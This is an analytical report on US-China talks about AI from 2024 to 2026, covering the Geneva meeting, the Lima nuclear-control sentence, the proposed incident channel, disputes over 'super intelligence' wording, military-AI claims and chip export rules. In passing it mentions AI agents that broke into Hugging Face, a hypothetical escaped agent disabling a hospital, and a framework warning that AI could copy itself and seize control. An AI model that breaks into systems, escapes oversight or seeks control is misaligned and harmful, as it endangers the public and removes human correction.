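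A Soviet false alarm in 1983 shows why this matters. A satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched several missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false and reported a malfunction. Human control helped only because he was willing to doubt the computer. An officer who had seen an AI system give a thousand correct warnings might be much less willing to doubt it.

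The sentence does not apply to conventional forces either, although a war between two nuclear powers would probably start with them. An AI system could mistake a fishing boat for a warship and sink it, or direct conventional missiles at a radar station that also warns of nuclear attack. The American text's line about prudence in military AI comes closest to addressing this, but it is one of the lines missing from the Chinese text.

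The readouts also don't define human control or include a way to check it. Inspectors would need to see how each country authorises and transmits launch orders, which both would be very reluctant to show a rival. There is not much need for checks, since no government wants to hand its most destructive weapons to a machine that might malfunction. But this also means the promise does little to reduce the danger, because both countries would have kept humans in control without it.

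Sullivan similarly conceded to reporters that day that he saw no imminent risk of anyone putting AI in charge of nuclear weapons. He was more worried about the long-term risk of two nuclear powers with advanced AI being unable to agree on "basically anything" in these fields, and he presented the sentence as a basic principle they could build on. He also said he had no assurance that Trump would carry it forward.

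Later judgements mostly differ in tone. GZERO called the agreement a big victory for Biden. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a report from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government nuclear weapons laboratory, called the talks' results modest and the Lima agreement their most significant advance. Sullivan (2026), who has an obvious interest in the agreement's reputation, conceded in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that its sentence might sound like "diplomatic low-hanging fruit", but described it as the two presidents' first substantive joint statement on AI's risks to national security. The two governments returned to the subject of human control in November 2026.

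### Why the talks produced so little

Four people who attended the Geneva meeting described it to the Los Angeles Times for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). They said the American delegation arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese officials dismissed its concerns about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls, which they considered another attempt to hold China back.

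This fits the Chinese readout, but the high hopes are hard to reconcile with American officials' promise before the meeting of only an exchange of views. The officials may have been lowering expectations in public while privately hoping for more. The participants may also remember the meeting as more disappointing than it was.

Singer (2026), a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, argues in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the two sides wanted to discuss different subjects. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted relief from export controls. A "chips for safety" deal, in which the United States sold China better chips in return for stronger safety measures, could have connected the two subjects. Washington rejected that idea in 2024, and Singer thinks it should do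 so again. Without such a deal, Chinese officials had little to gain in Geneva from treating the American agenda as urgent.

*A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 Asia Society analysis, attributes the end of the Geneva channel mainly to its staffing, more than to the disagreement between the two sides, because generalist diplomats and White House officials ran it instead of bodies that could test frontier models and had authority over them. A new administration replaces such officials, and there was no permanent office to continue their work. Neither side put arms control specialists in charge of the talks.

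Singer and the Asia Society disagree about the technical expertise at the talks. Singer says the Americans brought technical experts, while the Asia Society found such expertise "sorely lacking". The published lists can't resolve this because they name agencies and the heads of delegation but hardly anyone else. They do show that Singer's description of the Chinese side is too simple. Along with its diplomats, China sent the internet regulator, which already enforced rules on generative AI, and two ministries that deal with technology.

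The institutional explanation helps explain why the Lima meeting produced an agreement and the Geneva talks did not. Two presidents can agree that humans should control nuclear weapons without anyone testing a model. To agree on when a model is too dangerous to release, each government would have needed a body with the skills and authority to judge, and neither had one. But such bodies would not have made China take runaway AI more seriously or made the United States willing to discuss its chip controls, and they probably would not have bound Trump to continue Biden's talks.

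Sullivan has emphasised distrust, telling the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese "naturally view" American proposals to limit a capability "as being a trap". This suspicion had some basis, since the United States was asking China to worry about advanced AI while restricting the chips China needed to build it. Some American arguments for talks will not have eased it. Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat who handled export controls in Beijing, said in July 2026 that dialogue shows the United States where Chinese AI is going. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that she asked whether Americans wanted to lose the chance to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

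## What have the United States and China agreed on AI since 2025?

The United States and China have clearly agreed to hold official talks about AI's risks and benefits, and to set up an incident channel through which one government can warn the other of a serious AI accident or attack. Both governments announced this in September 2026. In November President Trump and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, claimed that a meeting with China had produced two further agreements, on joint "guardrails" and on human involvement in military decisions. China's published account of that meeting is more general.

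The United States and China appear to have issued no joint text on AI in these two years. The table shows what each step is based on instead.

| Date and place | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2025, Busan | Xi suggests cooperation on AI | Xi's remarks |
| May 2026, Beijing | Agreement to resume official AI talks | Beijing's confirmation after the summit, and press reports |
| 20 September 2026, New York | Talks on AI | Both sides' accounts |
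| 20 September 2026, New York | Proposal for incident alerts | American officials' remarks |
| 23–25 September 2026, Washington | A dialogue and an incident channel | Separate American and Chinese texts |
| 23–25 September 2026, Washington | Use of the term "super intelligence" | American text |
| 10 November 2026, New York | Plan to exchange methods of testing models | Bessent's speech |
| 19 November 2026, Shenzhen | More cooperation on AI | Chinese readout |
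| 19 November 2026, Shenzhen | Joint guardrails | Trump's remarks |
| 19 November 2026, Shenzhen | Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's remarks |

### Busan, October 2025

The Trump administration did not resume the Geneva talks after taking office in January 2025, and the two governments, which were occupied with a trade war, appear to have held no official talks on AI that year. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, their first in-person meeting in six years. They talked for an hour and 40 minutes, mostly about tariffs, rare earths and soybeans.

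Xi named AI as a field where the two countries could work together, along with illegal immigration, telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases. The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025) reported that it was unclear how the White House had responded. China's account of the Woodside meeting had similarly put AI next to drug control.

The Americans talked about AI mainly as something to sell. Trump said he had discussed computer chips with Xi and that China would talk to Nvidia about buying some, according to The Independent's *Trade takeaways from Trump's meeting with Chinese leader Xi*.

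The Diplomat pointed out that several informal deals between the two countries collapsed in 2025 because the two sides disagreed about what each had committed to. That is a good reason to be careful with the claims that followed in 2026.

### Beijing, May 2026

After Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026, the first visit to China by an American president since 2017, Beijing confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance. According to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, one concern they share is misuse of AI by terrorists and criminal gangs. Chow reported that senior people in both countries had also been alarmed by the skill at cyberattacks of Anthropic's Mythos model, released a month before the visit.

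This was little more than an agreement to talk. In July, Chow could still report few details of the planned dialogue. Contributors to a DigiChina forum at Stanford University, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, were also unsure what the channels announced at the summit would lead to.

The two governments presented the summit differently. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May described a "historic deal" for American workers, farmers and industry. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026), Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, compared the American and Chinese readouts and concluded that Washington "came away advertising deals" while Beijing "came away advertising a doctrine".

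The doctrine was a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Both governments used the phrase, though Liu argues that they meant different things by it. China later described the AI talks as integral to this relationship. Beijing may therefore treat the talks as a sign of overall relations, which would put them at risk whenever the two countries quarrel about something else.

On 21 July Reuters reported plans for the dialogue, according to Asia Times (2026). Asia Times expected frontier-model risks and intellectual property protection to lead the agenda when Xi visited Washington in September. The first talks took place a few days before that visit, four months after the Beijing summit. Under the Biden administration, the Geneva talks took place six months after the Woodside summit.

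### New York, 20 September

Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, and its trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, on a Sunday at JPMorgan's Manhattan headquarters. Most of the agenda was trade.

Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He told reporters that it was very important to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the world's two leading AI powers, and described the proposal as a line of communication, well short of a treaty. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Greer ruled out any discussion of export controls on chips, as American officials had before the Geneva talks.

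Chinese officials said much less. Li said the talks had been "not bad" and confirmed that AI had come up. The official readout, published in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one sentence on AI: the teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues". It does not mention Bessent's proposal. When Stanciuc wrote the next day, Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal, and the two sides had agreed to meet again about AI but had not chosen a date, place or format.

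The American proposal may have been more modest than the original plan. According to Stanciuc, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported earlier in September that the Americans would raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of agents, and would ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. Neither government has said publicly whether those subjects came up in New York.

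Four days later, He Yadong, a spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry, called the meeting the two countries' "first dialogue on AI" under their economic and trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). China had also called the Geneva talks a first meeting, but the two claims are compatible because the Geneva talks were separate from the trade mechanism. However, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, described the round planned for November as the "inaugural" one. Because these labels are inconsistent, the number of rounds is a poor measure of progress in the talks.

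Diplomats and White House staff ran the Geneva meeting, while a cabinet secretary and a vice-premier led the one in New York. These two have far more authority to settle issues and more direct access to their presidents. But they are economic officials, so the Asia Society's complaint that Geneva lacked people who could test a frontier model seems to apply at least as strongly to the New York talks.

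### Washington, 23 to 25 September

Xi arrived in Washington three days after the New York talks. At the White House on 24 September, he said the two countries had the capability and responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control", as DNA's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* reported. Trump had said beforehand that AI would be a major topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is".

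The White House published a fact sheet on the results on 25 September, and China's Foreign Ministry published an eight-point list the next day. The table compares the two, using Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, for the American text and Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* for the Chinese one.

| Subject | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
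|---|---|---|
| Talks | A "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | A dialogue on AI |
| Topics | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November | In November |
| Warnings | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |
| Name of the technology | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" |

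These texts are much closer to each other than the Geneva readouts were. Neither government used its passage on AI to complain about the other, and both included the incident channel, which Beijing had not acknowledged five days earlier. There is no joint text, but each government has accepted the channel and the dialogue in its own published text, so the other can hold it to both.

The difference between "by" and "in" November affects what would count as keeping the promise. Under the American wording, almost any exchange on AI before the end of the month would be enough, including a conversation between the presidents. China's wording suggests a scheduled meeting.

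Neither text explains how the channel would work. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the White House announcement, noted that the announcement gave no starting date and did not explain which incidents would justify a call or what information each side would have to share. According to Yeni Şafak, the subjects Bessent suggested for later talks included how to respond to AI agents that nobody can control and how to stop criminals or terrorists from using AI to acquire cyber and biological weapons.

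Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought these limited results might be close to the most the two governments could agree on. He argued that cooperation is difficult because China is close enough to the American frontier to believe it can catch up. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that he still thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks of advanced AI and build some mutual confidence.

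China's Foreign Ministry announced that the two sides had also agreed at the summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The reported terms do not mention AI, but a working line between the militaries could matter more than the AI channel in some crises. If an autonomous drone strayed across a border, for example, commanders would have to explain its behaviour within minutes.

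### The argument over "super intelligence"

The White House recorded an agreement to use a new name for artificial intelligence. Trump posted that Xi seemed to like the name. He told reporters that he dislikes the word "artificial" because "it means it's fake".

China neither contradicted him nor adopted the term. Its Foreign Ministry said that it attached importance to the American position, and that all parties could discuss the wording and "seek consensus in light of the latest situation", which suggests that China had not yet agreed. Two days later the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, spoke of the "inter-governmental dialogue on AI", as quoted in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). He also repeated that the UN should be the main channel for global governance of AI, which the reported American text did not mention.

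China's reply politely let Trump keep his phrase. The disagreement over the term has done no visible harm so far, but it could cause problems in a joint text. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were not superintelligent in the usual sense, so a channel for "SI incidents", read literally, might not cover that kind of accident. The Trump administration presumably intends a broader meaning, but the negotiators would have to put it in the text.

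Trump also set limits on what he was willing to share. On 26 September he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he would "rather not integrate" with China. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News. He put the American lead at a year or more and said that some people put it at two years. Independent estimates are closer to six or seven months.

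### Bessent's speech, 10 November

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York, nine days before the presidents met again. He said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, which was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in control of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents.

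Pre-release testing was a new topic, as the September texts had mentioned only risks, benefits and incidents. It would move the talks from responding to accidents towards preventing them. The two countries also have the most to compare on testing, since CAISI already tests Chinese models and China already regulates its own public chatbots. However, an exchange of best practices would not oblige either country to test anything, and Bessent was describing an American expectation that China had not publicly endorsed.

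China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reports that he called for more cooperation in trade, technology and culture and for careful management of differences. Its account of his speech contains nothing about testing models or sharing alerts.

### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met for the third time in 2026 during the summit of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies. Xi hugged Trump at the airport, and the next day their talks continued over an unplanned lunch, which delayed their three-way meeting with the Russian president, Vladimir Putin.

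In the Chinese readout, the two sides promised greater cooperation on AI and drug control, and an action plan for their "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent AI's security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to China's state news agency, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The White House had not published its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared shortly after the summit.

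Trump gave the American account himself. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together, provided that regulation did not "destroy trillions of dollars of value". At the White House on 20 November, he said the problem with super intelligence was that "it may be too super", so he and Xi had agreed that "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us".

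Trump said at a press conference that the United States and China would make AI guardrails, a change of tone from two months earlier, when he had wanted to leave everything as it was. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, connects the change with growing technology outages in the United States, which had led Trump to replace his cyber director. He did not announce any guardrails, and nobody explained what they would restrict, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply in each country. At the same press conference, Trump repeated that "whoever wins SI wins".

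China's readout is compatible with Trump's claim without confirming it. "Cooperation" could include common rules, or it could mean a few more meetings.

### Did the presidents agree on military AI?

Bessent made a more specific claim the same day on CNBC, an American business channel. By his account, Trump and Xi both accepted that people should "always be involved in any military decisions" made by SI, which should not be autonomous "for major military actions". He had sat beside Trump at the start of the talks, so he was in a good position to know. But he also had a reason to make the agreement sound substantial, because he counted it among the trip's important results, and there were few others.

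The military agreement reported from the Shenzhen talks, if it exists, would go well beyond the sentence on nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima, because it would also cover conventional forces. The evidence for it is much weaker than for the Lima sentence, which both governments published in nearly the same words. No written statement from the Shenzhen talks included the military agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and the White House did not respond to The Epoch Times' request for more information before the newspaper published its report.

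Xi's remark about human control only slightly supports Bessent's account. It does not mention armed forces, and Xi had said much the same at the White House in September, when nobody announced a military agreement. Xi may have said more in private, or Bessent may have presented a general principle as a specific commitment.

It is also unclear what the commitment would cover. Frudd (2026), in the Epoch Times article *Bessent*, quotes the secretary as saying later in the interview that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This covers only the launch of large operations, whereas his first statement covered every military decision that an AI system makes.

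If a navy ordered an unmanned boat to guard a harbour, and the boat identified and sank an approaching vessel without human approval, this would break a rule that humans must take part in any military decision. It might well comply with a rule that covered only the launch of major operations, since an officer sent the boat out and a single sinking may not count as major. The second rule would allow quite a lot of autonomous fighting once a human had ordered an operation to begin.

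TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments would still have to decide which actions count as major and how involved a human must be. UDN's *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識 川習同意重大軍事決策須有人類把關*, a Taiwanese article relaying Reuters, reports that Bessent's agreement also included other safeguards, but does not list them.

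The United States is meanwhile expanding its use of autonomous weapons. Frudd reports that on 30 September Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to develop the military's AI and drones. The command could be compatible with what Bessent described, since humans could still order each operation, but a strict reading of his first wording would limit it considerably.

That day, Trump and Xi signed a declaration with Putin that covers the danger of nuclear war but not AI. Putin would have had to accept anything in it, so the omission does not disprove a US-China understanding on AI. Still, Trump and Xi left Shenzhen with a joint written commitment on nuclear risk but none on AI.

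### Did a separate session take place in November?

No November meeting of the dialogue can be confirmed, apart from the presidents' own conversation. The only specific date comes from *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, another article on the Taiwanese site UDN. It reports that the two sides had formally confirmed a session for "the 27th", evidently of November, and that officials were settling the agenda and the participants both online and in person. It does not name a source for the date.

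The article places the preparations under the trade consultation mechanism, as the Commerce Ministry had done with the New York talks. A caption in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), an opinion article of 24 November for the Chinese magazine Caixin, still gave November as the date of the next dialogue. This suggests that no separate session had attracted attention by then, although the caption may only repeat what the governments had announced in September.

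Neither government appears to have published a readout of an AI dialogue session on 27 November or any other day that month. By contrast, when American and Chinese officials discussed farm products in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, under the Board of Trade that the presidents had agreed to create in May, China's Commerce Ministry announced the meeting the next day, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). If the AI dialogue had met three days later under related arrangements, a similar announcement would be likely. Its absence is mild evidence that the session was delayed, though the officials may have met quietly, or a readout may have drawn little notice.

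Either government could still claim to have kept its word, because Trump and Xi discussed AI on 19 November. That conversation would satisfy the White House's promise of an exchange by November. Only a generous reading would count it as the dialogue China promised for November, and a few minutes between presidents cannot replace a meeting of specialists.

### Does the incident channel work yet?

Nothing public indicates that US and Chinese officials can already use the channel. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent spoke of an agreement to establish it, and ifeng reported that he hoped to build it together with China. Neither description fits a working channel. The governments do not seem to have named the offices at each end or announced a test.

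The two governments may also lack the rules that would make it useful. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then need a common threshold for notifying each other, he said. In an emergency, an American official could contact a Chinese one through an embassy or the trade negotiators, but that was possible before September.

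### The G20 summit in Miami

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit of large economies, on 14 and 15 December at Trump's golf club in Doral, near Miami. Both governments announced the plan in September. It would be their fourth meeting of the year. No AI agenda item for the meeting appears to be public, and neither government has said it will present the joint guardrails there.

Trade is likely to take up much of the summit. The tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027, less than four weeks afterward, and China has threatened countermeasures against new American limits on chips. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that Xi's team would have to "negotiate night and day" with the friendlier parts of the administration before the Miami summit. Because the AI dialogue began as part of the trade talks, a breakdown over tariffs or chips could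 easily stop it too.

Trump may also be less able to deliver what he promises. His party lost control of both chambers of Congress in the elections of 3 November, and Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that this had reduced his freedom to act. Binding limits on American AI developers would need a new law, though an incident channel or an exchange of testing methods probably would not. Some Democrats in Congress want far stricter limits than Trump has suggested.

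The easiest step for the presidents in Miami would be to put Bessent's military claim in writing. Biden and Xi agreed on one sentence in Lima, and a similar one would establish whether Xi accepts that humans must take part in every military decision, that they must take part only in large ones, or just that AI should stay under human control.

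## What does each government want from the talks, and do the talks reduce risk?

The United States wants to stay ahead of China in AI and avoid international rules, but it accepts narrow talks with Beijing about accidents and misuse. China wants an equal part in setting global rules and an end to American restrictions on its technology industry. Both say that people must stay in control of AI, which is enough common ground for them to keep meeting, but each refuses to give the other what it wants most.

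### American aims

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that his government would accept no "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He supported international dialogue, provided it did not "drift towards global governance", according to Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*. He said American representatives would regulate for Americans, and other governments should do the same for their own people.

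In New Delhi in February, he had offered other countries "real AI sovereignty" instead of global governance. He defined this sovereignty as "owning and using best-in-class technology for the benefit of your people", according to Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. He was speaking at a session on American AI exports, so in practice it would largely mean buying American products.

Trump is blunter. At the General Assembly in September he said the United States led China "by a lot" and dismissed warnings that AI could "kill us all", MeriTalk reported. In Shenzhen on 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", his term for AI. He admitted that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC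 summit in China* (2026). A day later he announced that he and Xi Jinping would make "joint guardrails".

These positions are consistent if Trump mainly objects to a global body that could overrule the United States and is less worried about a promise he makes to Xi himself. But because he refuses to "control or stifle" AI, he could accept only guardrails that place little burden on American developers.

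Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the talks, had to explain on CNBC how the United States could limit military AI together with China and still win the race. He called these "two very different" matters. According to Frudd, Bessent said that the United States "must stay ahead" and that keeping a human involved in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition".

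Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told Voice of America that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an adversary does. Waiting for human approval would give up some of that speed, and an army will be reluctant to wait unless it believes its adversary is waiting too.

Bessent also said that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, which he called dangerous. He said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ran on OpenAI's models. If American officials treat dangerous AI as a Chinese product, they will find it hard to discuss accidents as a shared problem.

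### A quarrel over chips in Washington

The Trump administration's public disagreement is more about export controls than about the talks. It concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of helping Chinese firms obtain advanced Nvidia chips. Megaspeed says it takes its obligations under American export law very seriously.

Bessent said on 13 November that the Treasury, War and State departments and the US trade representative had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. He said the Commerce Department "has the pen", which placed the blame on its secretary, Howard Lutnick. *Trump's inner circle throws Howard Lutnick under the bus* (Mollman, 2026) adds that Commerce denied reports of a confrontation between Bessent and Lutnick at the White House.

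The president's own policy is not entirely clear either. *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying that Trump had "made it very clear China should not receive any Nvidia chips above H100s". Yet the United States licenses sales to China of the H200, which has more and faster memory than the H100. Bessent may have misspoken, or officials may disagree about what the president decided. Either way, a Chinese negotiator has reason to wonder whether a promise from the Treasury secretary would bind the Commerce Department, which issues the licences.

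### Chinese aims

Unlike the United States, China does not object to international oversight of AI, provided that it takes place within the UN (The Irish Times, *Are global controls needed for AI?*, 2026). At a Security Council debate in September 2025, Kratsios rejected global governance of AI. China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, spoke next and supported "the U.N. playing a central role in AI governance" (NBC News, *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*).

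Beijing gives up little by taking this position. The General Assembly can only make recommendations, and China has a veto in the Security Council, whose decisions can bind states. A UN-centred order would give China a large say over everyone's rules, and nobody could impose a rule on China. The position may still be sincere, since many governments with no veto also prefer the UN.

China also wants an equal seat where countries set AI standards, as Lim put it. The bilateral dialogue partly meets this aim by treating China as one of only two countries whose agreement matters. Beijing may value that even if the talks achieve nothing else.

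Xi says AI should remain under human control, and Americans who worry about runaway systems use the same words, but Chinese officials have a broader idea of control. The Commerce Ministry promised in October that Chinese AI would be "safe, controllable, and reliable", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). In Chinese policy documents, "controllable" can also describe technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers, and the government controls what chatbots may say about politics. An agreement to keep AI "under control" could therefore mean quite different things in Beijing and Washington.

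The ministry was responding to an American order that federal civilian agencies stop using Chinese AI. China's most concrete aim is to end such measures, especially the limits on chips. In his UN speech, Ma connected this aim with global rules by also calling for a "fair and nondiscriminatory environment for technological development".

### China's rules at home

Chinese regulation backs Beijing's statements about safety more than critics sometimes acknowledge. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a chatbot capable of influencing public opinion have had to assess its security and register it with the authorities. Under a 2024 technical standard, they should test it with a bank of at least 2,000 questions and get acceptable answers at least 90% of the time.

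Most of that testing checks for content such as threats to state power, discrimination and false information. A model could pass and still be very good at breaking into a hospital's network. The 2023 rules also exempt research and any service that a company does not offer to the Chinese public, so they do not cover a powerful model that a developer keeps in-house.

China addresses more extreme dangers in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee first published in September 2024. The first version listed the possibility that a future AI would acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from people. A second version, a year later, paid more attention to loss of control and to open-source models, and a third followed in September 2026. Chinese officials reportedly regarded loss of control as merely academic in Geneva in May 2024, but Chinese experts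 and regulators evidently no longer see it that way.

The framework's weakness is that it is guidance, so a regulator can punish a company for ignoring it only where a law or mandatory standard contains the same requirement. Chinese regulators do enforce the rules they care about most. In 2025 the internet regulator said it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products in the first stage of a campaign against misuse such as face-swapping and voice cloning. There is no comparable public record of them stopping the release of a model because it could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and developers still release their best models with open weights.

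The US federal government does more public testing for dangerous capabilities than China's does, through CAISI, but it has mostly relied on voluntary cooperation from developers. Neither country appears to have a national law that requires a developer to prove a model is safe before using it internally. Each government can therefore point to a real gap in the other's rules.

### How chip controls affect the talks

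The United States refused to negotiate over export controls in Geneva and kept them off the agenda in New York. Stanciuc reports that the exclusion covered chipmaking equipment as well as chips, and that export controls are the subject Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. American officials do not want China to learn that it can get better chips by showing concern about safety.

Chips are off the agenda for the talks, but the United States is still tightening its controls on them. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which handles export controls, announced a rule on overseas data centres. China could not legally buy the most advanced American chips, but its companies could rent them abroad. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026),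 a supplier now needs a licence to ship such chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another restricted country.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". BIS scores a chip by multiplying the trillions of operations the chip can do each second by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 does nearly 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The limit is therefore about 750 H100s, the figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from TechCrunch.

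That is small for frontier AI. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on a version of the H100 that Nvidia had adapted for China. On 750 such chips, that would take about five months, and frontier models in 2026 need many times more computing. So without a licence, the rule lets Chinese companies rent enough chips abroad for ordinary business, but not enough to train a leading model.

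Suppliers also need licences to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where Washington sees a high risk of smuggling. Singapore had just signed the San Francisco Declaration as an American partner. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get approval, and systems that recommend products or posts are exempt, according to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*. BIS will consider applications case by case, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains, so Washington could apply the rule more strictly or leniently without rewriting it.

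BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Bessent had promised an exchange on testing AI in his speech of 10 November, and six days later his department's rule cut Chinese developers off from American computing power. Legal 500 expected the rule to take effect on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting.

China's Commerce Ministry responded that the rule departed from "the important consensus reached by the two heads of state." In the same statement, published in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the ministry threatened countermeasures but also asked for a return to consultation. The Foreign Ministry called the rule economic coercion. Chen Hong, a scholar at East China Normal University, blamed domestic pressure and "departmental power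 struggles" in Washington, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*.

Neither ministry's reported statement threatened to end the AI dialogue, and two days later Xi received Trump warmly. This suggests Beijing is willing to keep the two subjects apart when it values the meeting enough. No public record confirms that the session China had promised for November took place. The rule may have delayed it, but there is no direct evidence of that.

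Washington does bargain over export controls, but for rare earths rather than AI safety. In April 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for China. It reversed the decision in July, which Lutnick linked to a deal on rare earths. After the Busan summit that autumn, the United States suspended for a year a rule that extended export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China suspended new limits on rare-earth exports. Beijing could reasonably conclude that withholding minerals wins concessions on technology, whereas cooperating on AI safety does not.

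### Reasons to talk

Supporters of the dialogue do not expect it to produce a treaty. Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said the "low-hanging fruit" was a conversation about how each country sees the risks, according to VOA. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI-driven cyberattack that accidentally shuts down a hospital.

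Chan's example shows how talks could reduce risk even between governments that distrust each other. If an escaped American AI agent disabled a hospital in Wuhan, Beijing might suspect a deliberate attack and retaliate. Washington would want to explain, and Beijing would want to know the truth before starting a conflict over a mistake. Talks can do less to end a race than to prevent such a misunderstanding, because the two governments' interests are much less aligned on slowing down. A government that means to race gains by persuading the other to stop.

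Some evidence suggests that officials learn from meetings. The Americans who went to Geneva learned that their Chinese counterparts cared more about chips than about runaway AI systems, which was disappointing but useful. By September 2026, the two governments described the purpose of their dialogue in almost the same words. That year's incidents probably explain more of the change than the talks do, since the capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed both governments before the dialogue resumed.

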